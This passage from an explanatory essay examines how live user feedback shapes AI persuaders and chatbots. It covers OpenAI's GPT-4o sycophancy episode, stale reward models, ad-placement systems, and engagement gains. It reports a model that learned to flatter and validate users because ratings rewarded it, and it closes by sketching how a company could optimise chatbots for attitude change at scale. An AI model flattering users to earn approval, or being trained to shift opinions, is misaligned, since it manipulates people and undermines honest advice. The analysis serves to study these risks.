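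In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The live test couldn't reveal this because it relied on much the same signals as the new reward, so if people gave flattery a thumbs-up, the test would favour a flattering model too.

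OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, this is the best-documented case of feedback from ordinary users helping to produce a model that encourages people in harmful directions. Nobody had instructed the model to promote a view, so the case resembles the accidental persuasion that worried Altman, but a model that validates what people already feel will mostly strengthen their existing views.

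### What a live loop corrects

Suppose a simulator predicts that 4% of people will click on a message that says "last chance", but only 2.5% would. A persuader trained on a frozen copy of that simulator will keep writing such messages. On a live platform, 100,000 views would reveal the true rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, and the next version of the simulator could learn from them. The persuader would then stop using the phrase unless it worked.

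A fixed audience model can become inaccurate within a month, as happened with Meta's characters. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted which reply annotators would prefer 60.8% of the time in September's interactive chats, but only 50.3% of the time in October's, which is no better than guessing. A model retrained with data up to December was right 66.9% of the time on December's chats. The chatbot had changed over those months, but the topics and characters may have changed too, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from the chatbot's training.

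Nie and colleagues also trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on conversations with its latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. The copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. The experiment varied the training conversations but not the reward model, so it supports starting simulated conversations from recent real ones, as Suh and colleagues suggest.

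Fresh data help only if they come from people. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a system for placing advertisements in chatbot replies, updates its click predictor in every round of training, but a language model plays the users. The predictor can learn to predict that model well and still be wrong about people. *AdNanny* (2026) takes part of its reward from click predictors that stay fixed throughout training. Even AdLlama learned from a single batch of past results. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the performance of AI-written advertisements back into training, which would let the model keep learning from new results.

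A platform that owns the traffic has a large advantage. If two texts have click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, it takes about 120,000 views of each to tell reliably which is better. A large platform gets those views in normal operation, and its customers may pay for the experiment. The 7 million pairs used to train AdLlama came from comparisons that advertisers ran to improve their own sales. A university or small company can buy some advertisements and learn from them, but it can't see other advertisers' results.

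But live feedback is slow. Meta released eight versions of its characters in about nine months, while Liu and colleagues updated their persuader 60 times in a single training run. Companies therefore still train against a model of their users between releases, then use live data to correct that model. This combines the speed of simulation with regular checks against real behaviour, and is probably the most effective way available to train a persuader.

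Training on live user feedback can't fix a reward for the wrong thing, even though it corrects wrong predictions about what people will do. For example, more thumbs-up data would have made GPT-4o better at earning thumbs-ups. Nie and colleagues decided against using such signals directly in RL, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They relied mainly on annotators' judgements and used the signals only to help select training examples.

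### What clicks and conversation time say about persuasion

The live results are hard to compare with one another, and harder still to compare with shifts in opinion.

| System | Compared with | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Model trained by imitation | Clicks per view | +6.7% |
| Baidu's search advertisements | Model trained by imitation | Conversions per view | About +3.7% |
| Taobao's search ranking | Systems trained on past purchases | Revenue | Over +2% |
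| Chai's chatbot | The same chatbot without selection | Users active on day 30 | +30.3% |
| Meta's characters, version 11 | Previous version | Engagement depth | +18.2% |
| Meta's characters, version 12 | Previous version | Engagement depth | −2.9% |
| Meta AI with a large reward for hearts | The same assistant without it | Hearts per reply | +28% |

These are all relative changes, whereas results from the opinion trials are given in points on a 100-point scale. The 28% rise in hearts is 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, and the 6.7% rise in clicks is two more clicks per thousand views. Chai also started with a weak chatbot that had no reward model, while Meta's advertising system had already been optimised for years, so a small gain for Meta may have been harder to achieve.

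A purchase is the most relevant of these measures. When a company randomly assigns the text, extra purchases are evidence that the text changed someone's behaviour, but they don't show why. The buyer may have come to believe something new about the product, or may have already wanted it and clicked on the first clear offer. The second is especially likely with search advertisements, which reach people who are already looking for something. The payments in Chen's matchmaking data followed long conversations, but those parents had also come looking for the service.

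A click shows even less, because people can click on a headline they disagree with. Conversation time mostly shows that someone found the chatbot entertaining or comforting, and a person could talk to one of Chai's characters every evening for a year without changing any political opinion.

Attention still matters to a persuader, because a lack of it is the most likely reason that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on elections. But gains as small as AdLlama's wouldn't provide enough of it. If the campaign that texted voters in Wisconsin had received 6.7% more replies, it would have heard from only about 700 more people. A companion app offers a much better opportunity, because its users already come back by choice and a persuader could spread its case over many conversations. None of these studies tested whether that would work.

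A company could measure attitude change by asking a random sample of users for their opinion on an issue before and after they discuss it with a chatbot. If it then trained the chatbot on the answers, it would be optimising for persuasion itself. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them answered such questions, the company would collect 500,000 measurements of attitude change every week, almost nine times the number of conversations used to train Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model.
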